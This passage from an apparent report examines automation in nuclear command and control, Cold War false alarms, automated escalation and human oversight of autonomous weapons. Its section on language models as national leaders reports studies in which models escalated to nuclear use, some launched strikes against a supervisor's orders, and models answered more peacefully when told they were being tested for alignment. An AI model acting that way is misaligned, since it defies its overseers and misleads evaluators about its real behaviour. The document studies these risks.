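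The instructions also set a default in case the president did not answer. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a record of a White House meeting in October 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two was responsible. "This was dangerous," President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said of these orders. Johnson changed them to allow a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

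No commander ever used this authority, so we can't tell from the record how well any of them would have judged an attack. Pre-delegation remained the default for years, even though senior officials had worried about it since 1961. Blair's research indicates that it continued until at least the late 1980s. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of it still existed.

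### Two American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw anomalies within a minute because they received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, and nobody needed to call the president into a missile attack conference.

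By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nuclear forces received no order to raise their alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account was secret, and he wrote it within two weeks of the event with access to the people involved.

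Brown concluded that the system had worked as designed, and it had. But the conference took six minutes to reach its verdict, which is short compared with the flight of a land-based missile but about as long as the entire warning time for a launch from a nearby submarine. If submarines had really fired 200 missiles from close to the coast, the first might have landed before the conference reached its verdict.

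The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the count at SAC had jumped to 200, and that SAC had taken less than two minutes to send its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screen began showing 200 missiles 12 minutes after the first false display. This alarm also led to a threat assessment conference, which prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

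The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the error. Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, because the boards displaying the missile counts also showed that no sensor had detected anything. The numbers changed without a logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. The fault returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

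The check worked in 1979 and 1980 because the officers had evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. But the evidence was only partly independent. The satellites and the main submarine-warning radars sent data to all four posts, while the other radars sent data only to NORAD, so a fault at NORAD could have misled every post about what those other radars had detected.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. In the middle of the night, Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Before the check was complete, Brzezinski, the president's closest adviser on the matter, was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this on 9 November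 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits the June alarm, as does the count of 2,200, since the faulty chip produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

After the June alarms, NORAD removed missile counts from its test messages. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any sign of an attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors first. Starting the engines was a sensible default because it protected the bombers and was easy to reverse. But doing it often enough could have taught crews to ignore alerts, or alarmed the Soviet Union.

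Sagan, whose work on accidents the previous section described, thought officials took too much comfort from these episodes. A false display could have coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In March 1980, for example, a Soviet submarine training exercise led to a threat assessment conference because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the faulty chip had malfunctioned that night, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the display showed false ones. Hart and Goldwater worried instead that officers searching for the source of bad data might respond too slowly to a real attack that followed it.

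### What Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, while Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that Petrov reported a system malfunction. The accounts are compatible if Keating means that Petrov did not tell his superiors of an attack.

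In later interviews, Petrov said he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. He had to report before Soviet ground radars could check the warning, because they could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. The radars never confirmed the launches, and investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

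| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Two submarine missiles, then 200, later land-based missiles too | Five land-based missiles |
| Who judged it false | Four command posts and a senior conference | Four command posts and a senior conference | The duty officer |
| What exposed it | Satellites and radars showed nothing | No sensor data, and inconsistent displays | The small size of the attack, then silent radars |
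| Main reaction | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Bomber crews started engines, and a command aircraft took off | Petrov reported a malfunction |

People often credit Petrov with saving the world, and Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if he had trusted the machine. This is possible but hard to establish. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His military superiors would still have had to accept the warning, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order retaliation. In the meantime, the radars might have exposed the mistake by detecting no missiles. But the error would have been harder to stop at those levels, because the people there would have had a trained officer's confirmation, only minutes to decide and a strong fear of an American attack.

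### Perimeter and North Korea's law

The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility that nobody would be alive to give the order. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, would look for signs of a nuclear attack and check whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire rockets that, while in flight, would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

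Most accounts therefore say that Perimeter automated the delegation of launch authority, and possibly the choice of moment, but left the launch itself to people. Sources disagree on the details of how it worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz notes that dispute, yet Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow did deploy it. The declassified record also leaves unclear whether Russia still uses it and how much of it is now automatic. Blair was uneasy that it put launch orders in the hands of a few people "with so much automation".

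Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning if they know that their deaths would not prevent retaliation. The danger is that a broken communications link and a dead leadership can look the same from inside a bunker, as a broken link and a busy headquarters did to the crew near Tehran. Perimeter's crew would have depended on the system's own sensors to tell the difference, with very little chance to check them.

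North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, puts a similar threat in writing. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. If a hostile attack endangers the system that commands them, the law requires a nuclear strike to follow automatically and immediately, according to a plan decided in advance. Officers with pre-delegated orders could carry out that strike, so "automatically" does not necessarily mean that a computer would launch the missiles. The threshold is low, because the command system need only be in danger. A conventional strike on a headquarters might meet it, and so might an attack that only appears to be aimed at one.

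### Why some states may automate more

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with automation depends mainly on how sure it is of its *second-strike capability*, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state whose submarines will survive has time to check a warning, while one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first hour gains more from speed and may accept a system that makes more mistakes. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as more likely to be tempted by such a system. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could stem from its weakness in conventional forces.

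The argument is plausible, but Horowitz himself says there is too little evidence to test it. American history only partly supports it. The United States adopted pre-delegation in the 1950s, when it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and made the orders more restrained in 1968, after it had lost that lead. Eisenhower worried that an attack might kill the people who could order retaliation. A state with plenty of weapons that would survive an attack can therefore still be tempted to delegate or automate if its chain of command would not survive.

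The type of government may also matter. A dictator who fears that officers will disobey a launch order, or turn against him, might trust a machine more. He might equally refuse to give up personal control. Horowitz thinks the fear of disloyalty could be the stronger motive in the long run.

Engineers would have to use simulated data to train machine-learning software to recognise a nuclear attack, because there are no real attacks to learn from. If the armed forces trusted the software completely, they might remove the officers who could catch its mistakes, or keep them and teach them to defer to it. Yet software that detected launches sooner could give leaders more time to check, and tired people make errors that a machine would not. Horowitz thinks the greatest danger comes early in a technology's life, when users trust it more than its performance justifies.

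Schwartz and Horowitz consider a government that wants its enemies to know about its automation. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The threat may be more believable if a computer will carry it out regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All of them read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some, chosen at random, read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and the rest read that people would.

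Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament were nine points more willing to back down, though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates and therefore more cautious. The nine-point gap could also be due to chance, since just over 100 politicians were divided between two groups and the article gives no margin of error.

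Everyone was told in the scenario that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that without revealing the software, and would have a strong incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge these limits and advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

### Keeping the decision human

The false alarms are the best evidence for keeping people in control. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning systems indicated attacks and people decided that the warnings were wrong. A system that launched automatically at the first indication of an attack would have started a war in any of those years. Brown told Carter that such "human safeguards" would prevent irreversible action. In 2022, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions.

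Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, because a fast attack could destroy its leaders before they respond. A human decision that comes too late does nothing for deterrence. But their concern is whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack. Submarines that can hide for months, with commanders who can act on surviving orders, address that concern without letting a computer decide that an attack has begun.

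In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz call the agreement informal and would like a binding treaty that includes more nuclear powers, although they doubt that anyone could verify compliance. Russia and North Korea, whose systems cause the most concern, are not part of the 2024 agreement.

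The agreement also covers only the authority to launch, not the software that detects missiles, estimates their targets or writes the summary that a president reads. Keating uses the false report about the Chinese ship to show that a human decision can rest on a machine's mistake. A crew like Perimeter's would satisfy the agreement, as would a president who had five minutes and a single computer's assessment to go on, because in both cases a person would still order the launch.

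## Automated forces reacting to each other

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm that led American bomber crews to start their engines. If Soviet software had detected this and automatically put Soviet missiles on alert, American sensors might have picked up the real alert, and the officers checking the false alarm would have found evidence that seemed to confirm it. Two automated forces can turn one mistake into a series of real threats because each side may treat the other's automatic response as a warning.

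### Twelve exchanges in four minutes

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B patrol the same strait, and each lets its systems answer certain threats automatically. One of A's drones strays towards B's ship, and the ship jams it. A's software classifies jamming as the first step of an attack and switches on the radar that guides A's coastal missiles. B's software classifies that radar signal as a sign of an imminent launch and fires a missile at the radar. A's battery detects the launch and fires at the ship. Each response follows the rules of the side that made it and looks defensive to that side, and the exchange can continue without anyone making a new decision.

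Suppose each side's machines take 10 seconds to detect an action, classify it and respond, while a commander needs four minutes to learn what happened, check it and order a halt. In those four minutes, the machines can make 24 responses, 12 from each side. The missiles' flight time doesn't slow this down, because the sensors react to launches. If a missile takes a minute to arrive, the two sides can make about six more responses before it lands.

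By the time the review ends, the commander has to deal with two dozen launches and perhaps some deaths, and the stray drone hardly matters. This is one reason to doubt that armed forces can contain the danger by automating only low-level decisions. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article about a well-known model of military decisions (observe, orient, decide, act), argues that restricting AI to tactical tasks will do little to control its strategic effects. Horowitz describes how the effects could reach nuclear forces, since leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they can think may pre-delegate nuclear authority or plan to launch on warning.

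### What a limit changes

The size of each response matters as much as the number of responses. Suppose the first action is a single missile, and both sides intend only to match each attack, so they program their software to fire as many missiles as it detects. If the sensors count correctly, 24 responses add 24 missiles. But if both sides' sensors overcount by 20%, perhaps because they mistake debris for missiles, each response is 20% larger than the one before, and the 24th response alone is about 80 missiles.

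| Rule for automatic responses | Responses in four minutes | Missiles fired in response |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other side, with a correct count | 24 | 24 |
| Match the other side, with a 20% overcount | 24 | 471 |
| Same overcount, but never more than two missiles at once | 24 | 46 |
| Same overcount, but only two responses per side | 4 | 6 |
| Same overcount, but fire only two-thirds of the number detected | 24 | 4 |

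These figures are averages, and real batteries would run out of missiles long before firing 471. A limit on size keeps the exchange small but lets it continue until somebody intervenes, whereas a limit on number ends it after 40 seconds, leaving the commanders more than three minutes of quiet to finish their review.

One side can limit the number of automated responses without the other's agreement. If B's system holds fire after its second response, A's system has nothing left to react to. But B then has to accept that A fires last, and if A is attacking on purpose, it can fire a third time knowing that B's system will not respond.

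A limit interferes less with defence when it applies only to retaliation. A ship can't wait four minutes to shoot down an incoming missile, but the launcher on shore will often still be there after that time. A navy could therefore let its machines intercept missiles without approval and require a person to approve any shot at the enemy's territory. This would remove many of the automated reactions in the chain, though the other side's sensors might still misclassify an interceptor as an attack.

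### The comparison with the flash crash

Writers on this danger, including the analyst Paul Scharre, compare it with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. According to the American regulators' joint report, a large automated sell order helped start the fall. Fast trading programs then passed the same contracts back and forth, while many other traders withdrew and left few buyers. The fall in the main futures market stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

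The two cases are similar in their cause. Most of the programs did what their owners had designed them to do, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another. Testing any one of the programs, or any one of the systems in the strait, might have found nothing wrong.

The comparison with financial markets works less well for the remedy. The exchange could stop everyone at once because every trader in that market used it and had accepted its rules, but two hostile navies have no common authority that can pause them both. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

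In other ways, the comparison with automated trading makes war look more likely than it is. Missiles are far scarcer than trades, and unlike trading programs, automated forces are seldom in constant contact in peacetime. Traders who stopped buying also made the crash worse, whereas a force that stops firing ends its side of the exchange.

Adversaries can agree on partial substitutes for a financial exchange's rules. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. That information could help a commander recognise an accident, but there would be no equivalent of the five-second pause unless both sides also built one into their weapons.

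### RAND's wargame

There seems to be no confirmed case of a war that began with automated forces reacting to each other, so researchers have studied the danger through wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame between forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

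Using autonomy settings to signal resolve may be the more worrying result. A rival can see a warship move, but it can't see a software setting and may learn of it only when the system fires. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A player who raises the autonomy setting to look determined may therefore remove the people best able to notice that the opponent is backing off.

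One wargame shows that such escalation can happen but not how often. Even if it happened in only one crisis out of five, a single game would produce it 20% of the time. One game also cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with slower, crewed forces. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. The report's lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions and leads to insights the players had not thought of.

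### Language models as national leaders

More recent games have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an early experiment, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), five models made decisions for fictional nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar risks in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

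The most detailed results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear superpower. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

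At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. When a model took a step at the nuclear level, which could be just a threat or an alert, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had made the choice was informed. The opponent, like the systems in the strait, could detect the action but not the intention behind it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser, though still extreme, step before an accident escalated it to all-out war.

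GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn after which the losing side could not recover, and the model had as long to work out each move as in the open-ended games. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of facing certain defeat than about decisions made in seconds. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

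Other researchers doubt that the models themselves are the cause. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The two sides avoided war at first, and again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is the training texts, because published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down.

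Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war. Their average answer was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths mattered most for 12. A model that an armed force tests openly before buying could therefore appear more peaceful than it will be in use.

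All these experiments let the models make decisions that no known military system leaves to them. Patriot's automatic mode fires at tracks that meet fixed criteria, and Maven ranks targets for people to approve. Neither can choose to threaten a nuclear strike. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Running the same model more often wouldn't solve the problem. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale.

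The simulations are more relevant to the use of language models as advisers. Officers already use these models to write reports and rank targets, and a model that rarely suggests a concession could narrow the choices a commander considers. A better experiment would give serving officers the model's advice under time pressure and measure how often they follow it.

### Can automation restrain escalation?

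Automated forces may also make war less likely. When a missile destroys a drone, no crew dies, and the government that owned the drone faces less pressure for revenge. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with wargames and surveys and found that the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft.

The essay itself argues the opposite, that drones create a moral hazard in which leaders take greater risks because they don't bear the full consequences. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, apparently expecting little reaction. President Donald Trump ordered a strike in return, called it off less than an hour beforehand and approved cyberattacks instead. In 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on the drone's sensors.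 The essay concludes that neither Iran nor Russia would have been so bold against a crewed aircraft, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Its third case fits Lin-Greenberg's finding better than the essay suggests. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus. The drone started the sequence, but Israel widened its attack after losing a crewed jet. Russia eventually helped to end the fighting, partly serving the same purpose as the exchange's pause in 2010, though diplomacy worked more slowly. In all three cases, people made decisions between the main moves, and the cancelled American strike shows how much those decisions can matter.

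Lin-Greenberg and the essay can both be right, since drones may cause more clashes while making each one less likely to lead to war. If drones tripled the number of clashes but made each one a quarter as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war would fall by 25%. If each clash were instead half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would rise by 50%. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect.

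The argument about saving lives also applies only while machines are fighting other machines. An automatic response that hits a crewed ship or a barracks creates the same pressure for revenge as any other attack. In the example from the strait, the fourth response was a missile fired at a ship.

Automation could also make responses more predictable. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and a government could announce that its systems will never fire more than twice without a human order. A rival that believed this would have less reason to fear a sudden attack. But the rival can't inspect the software, and an update could remove the limit overnight. The rival might more easily believe a physical limit, such as loading only two missiles into any launcher that can fire automatically.

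## Human oversight of autonomous weapons: requirements, law and criticism

An officer who loads only two missiles into an automatic launcher limits what it can do without being there when it fires. Most of the public debate about autonomous weapons concerns a different kind of control, in which a person approves each attack shortly before it happens. The argument for requiring such approval has four premises:

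- Using force lawfully takes judgement about the particular situation.
- People can supply that judgement.
- Requiring a person to approve each attack ensures that they supply it.
- Because a person approved the attack, someone remains responsible for it.

Complying with international humanitarian law takes judgement. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Whether an attack is lawful can change quickly, because a lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon. Judging whether harm is disproportionate also means weighing likely deaths against a military advantage that no sensor can measure. Some targets require much less judgement, such as a missile that a ship shoots down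 over empty sea.

The evidence on whether people can supply the judgement is mixed. In Kosovo, staff noticed a farm tractor and refused a strike, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines, which feel neither fear nor anger, might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Even if he is right, a person could be a useful check on a better machine, provided the two make different mistakes.

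### When approval can stop a bad attack

An approval step secures good judgement only if the person approving has enough time, information that doesn't depend on the machine, the competence to interpret that information and real power to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the 20-person Maven team in the earlier example would have 72 seconds of staff time for each target. A rule could set a minimum review time, but the eight hours before the Kabul strike show that extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision.

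Officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 using sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The planners of the Minab strike had a label in a database, and having more planners approve the same label would have added little.

A competent operator has to understand both the weapon and the situation. The operator near Tehran may have known his launcher well enough to train others on it, but he didn't know which airliners were taking off.

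The power to refuse is the hardest condition to check, because an officer can have it on paper and still find it difficult to use. In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that armed forces that adopt AI decision-support systems to gain speed also pressure their staff to act on the output. Sometimes the best decision is to keep watching, but waiting looks like failure when the system is built to shorten the time to a strike.

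Paperwork can add to the pressure to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of September 2026 on approving counter-drone equipment. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. There is a good reason for this, since a rejection can leave a base undefended. The order does not change the rules for using the equipment. But if reviewers of air strikes worked under a similar rule, rejecting a strike would always take more effort than approving one.

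If each of the four conditions held in nine attacks out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about two-thirds of attacks, although the official record would still show that a person had approved every attack. In practice the conditions are linked, because an officer in a hurry also gathers less information and finds it harder to object.

### Meaningful human control

In April 2013, the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether their new weapons are lawful, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude control in name only. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained that someone who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, doesn't have such control.

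The phrase spread quickly, partly because people could use it without agreeing on what it meant. A government can use it to demand a human decision before every shot or to describe limits that a commander sets hours before the weapon finds a target.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if the process that produces those actions is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a weapon to be under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

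They call one condition *tracking*. It requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If Ukraine's account is right, the drone in Zaporizhzhia could respond to the shape of a propane tank but not to civilians standing near it. The presence of civilians is a strong reason to hold fire, so the drone would have failed this condition.

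The other condition, *tracing*, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Patriot met this condition poorly in 2003, when testers knew that it might misidentify aircraft but the crews who fired it did not.

On this account, having a person approve each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the two conditions. A badly informed Patriot operator might approve every shot and still fail both. A ship's gun can meet both without anyone approving its shots if it fires only at fast incoming missiles, in an area that a well-trained captain has checked and closed to other traffic.

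The conditions are hard to apply. A commander who wants a quick victory and a lawyer who wants to spare people on a crowded street may both have relevant reasons, and someone has to rank those reasons before engineers can build a system that responds to them. Nobody can test a weapon against every reason that might matter. The account is more useful for explaining afterwards why control was missing than for certifying in advance that a weapon is under control.

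### Responsibility without control

An approval step makes it easy to name someone after an accident, but that person may not deserve the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. This can protect the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it.

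In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat, who had not been watching the road, and declined to charge the company. Federal investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that monitoring a self-driving car produces.

The missile cases fit Elish's description to different degrees. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 shooting, although the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust a system with known faults. Iran put most of the blame for PS752 on one operator. He deserved some of it because he had broken a clear rule, but he was not solely responsible for the misaligned launcher or the decision to leave the airport open.

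A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This is sensible as law, because a court cannot try software. In practice, it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible but not the people who chose the software, the staffing and the pace.

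Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks oversight rules can themselves do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed software. An agency can answer criticism of the software by pointing to the person who has the final say.

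Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that case. Most of his examples come from civilian government, such as courts that use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An armed force can't publish everything about a weapon, but it could run trials in which the software gives its crews wrong recommendations, count how many they catch, and show the results to a legislature in private.

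### Control before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably reply that if a person can't do much in the last few seconds before an attack, control should come earlier, through the weapon's design, its testing, the rules of engagement and limits on where and for how long it may operate. A commander who sets those limits may have hours to think, with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff.

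Limiting the area and time in which an autonomous weapon operates can greatly reduce mistakes. For example, a drone that hunts military lorries might mistake certain civilian lorries for them. If these civilian lorries appear at a hypothetical rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will come across about four. If its commander confines it to 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will come across about one in every 20 flights.

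The limits reduce the number of real targets in the same proportion unless the commander knows roughly where those targets are. They therefore work best for a force with good intelligence. The commander still needs information, but at an earlier stage. A short time limit also keeps the commander's judgement from going out of date.

Control before launch can fail in the same ways as control at the last moment. A lawyer with too many weapons to review may approve them all, and testers may leave out a situation that later matters. The same September 2026 counter-drone order sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of such weapons, starting once reviewers have the information they need. That may be enough time for a jammer that other services already use, but it is short for new software whose behaviour depends on its surroundings.

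An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which under an earlier name criticised the testing of Aegis in 1988, gives some evidence of how well the Pentagon carries out this earlier work. It covers ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises what officials from the ten projects told the auditors. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of the ten posts it was allowed.

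An armed force that relies on early control needs to know whether the weapon still behaves as it did in testing, and three of these ten officials could not promise that anyone would check. However, ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which come from a memo that carries less weight than a formal instruction.

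### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on autonomous weapons mostly takes this earlier approach. The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

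The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2018 the United States told other governments that human judgement in this sense can mean wider involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it. What counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a decision.

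It is more specific about the work before an attack. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review every system. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and the services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement.

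New autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before troops receive them. If later changes to the software or intended targets take a weapon outside what those officials approved, the process starts again.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These systems must fire at objects such as missiles. The exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in automatic mode. It makes sense because such attacks leave little time for approval, but it removes extra scrutiny from the kind of weapon involved in several of the worst mistakes in this field. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

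Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose experiments on automation bias appear earlier, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not cover early scientific research.

Directive 3000.09 sets out how to get permission for autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone in the loop. The official who spoke to NOTUS also made the misleading claim that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when American forces use autonomous capabilities.

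The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, may fall outside it even when its output determines who is killed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover errors like the one at Minab, but officials would have to decide which of the many programs used in a strike count as part of the weapon.

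### American policy in 2026

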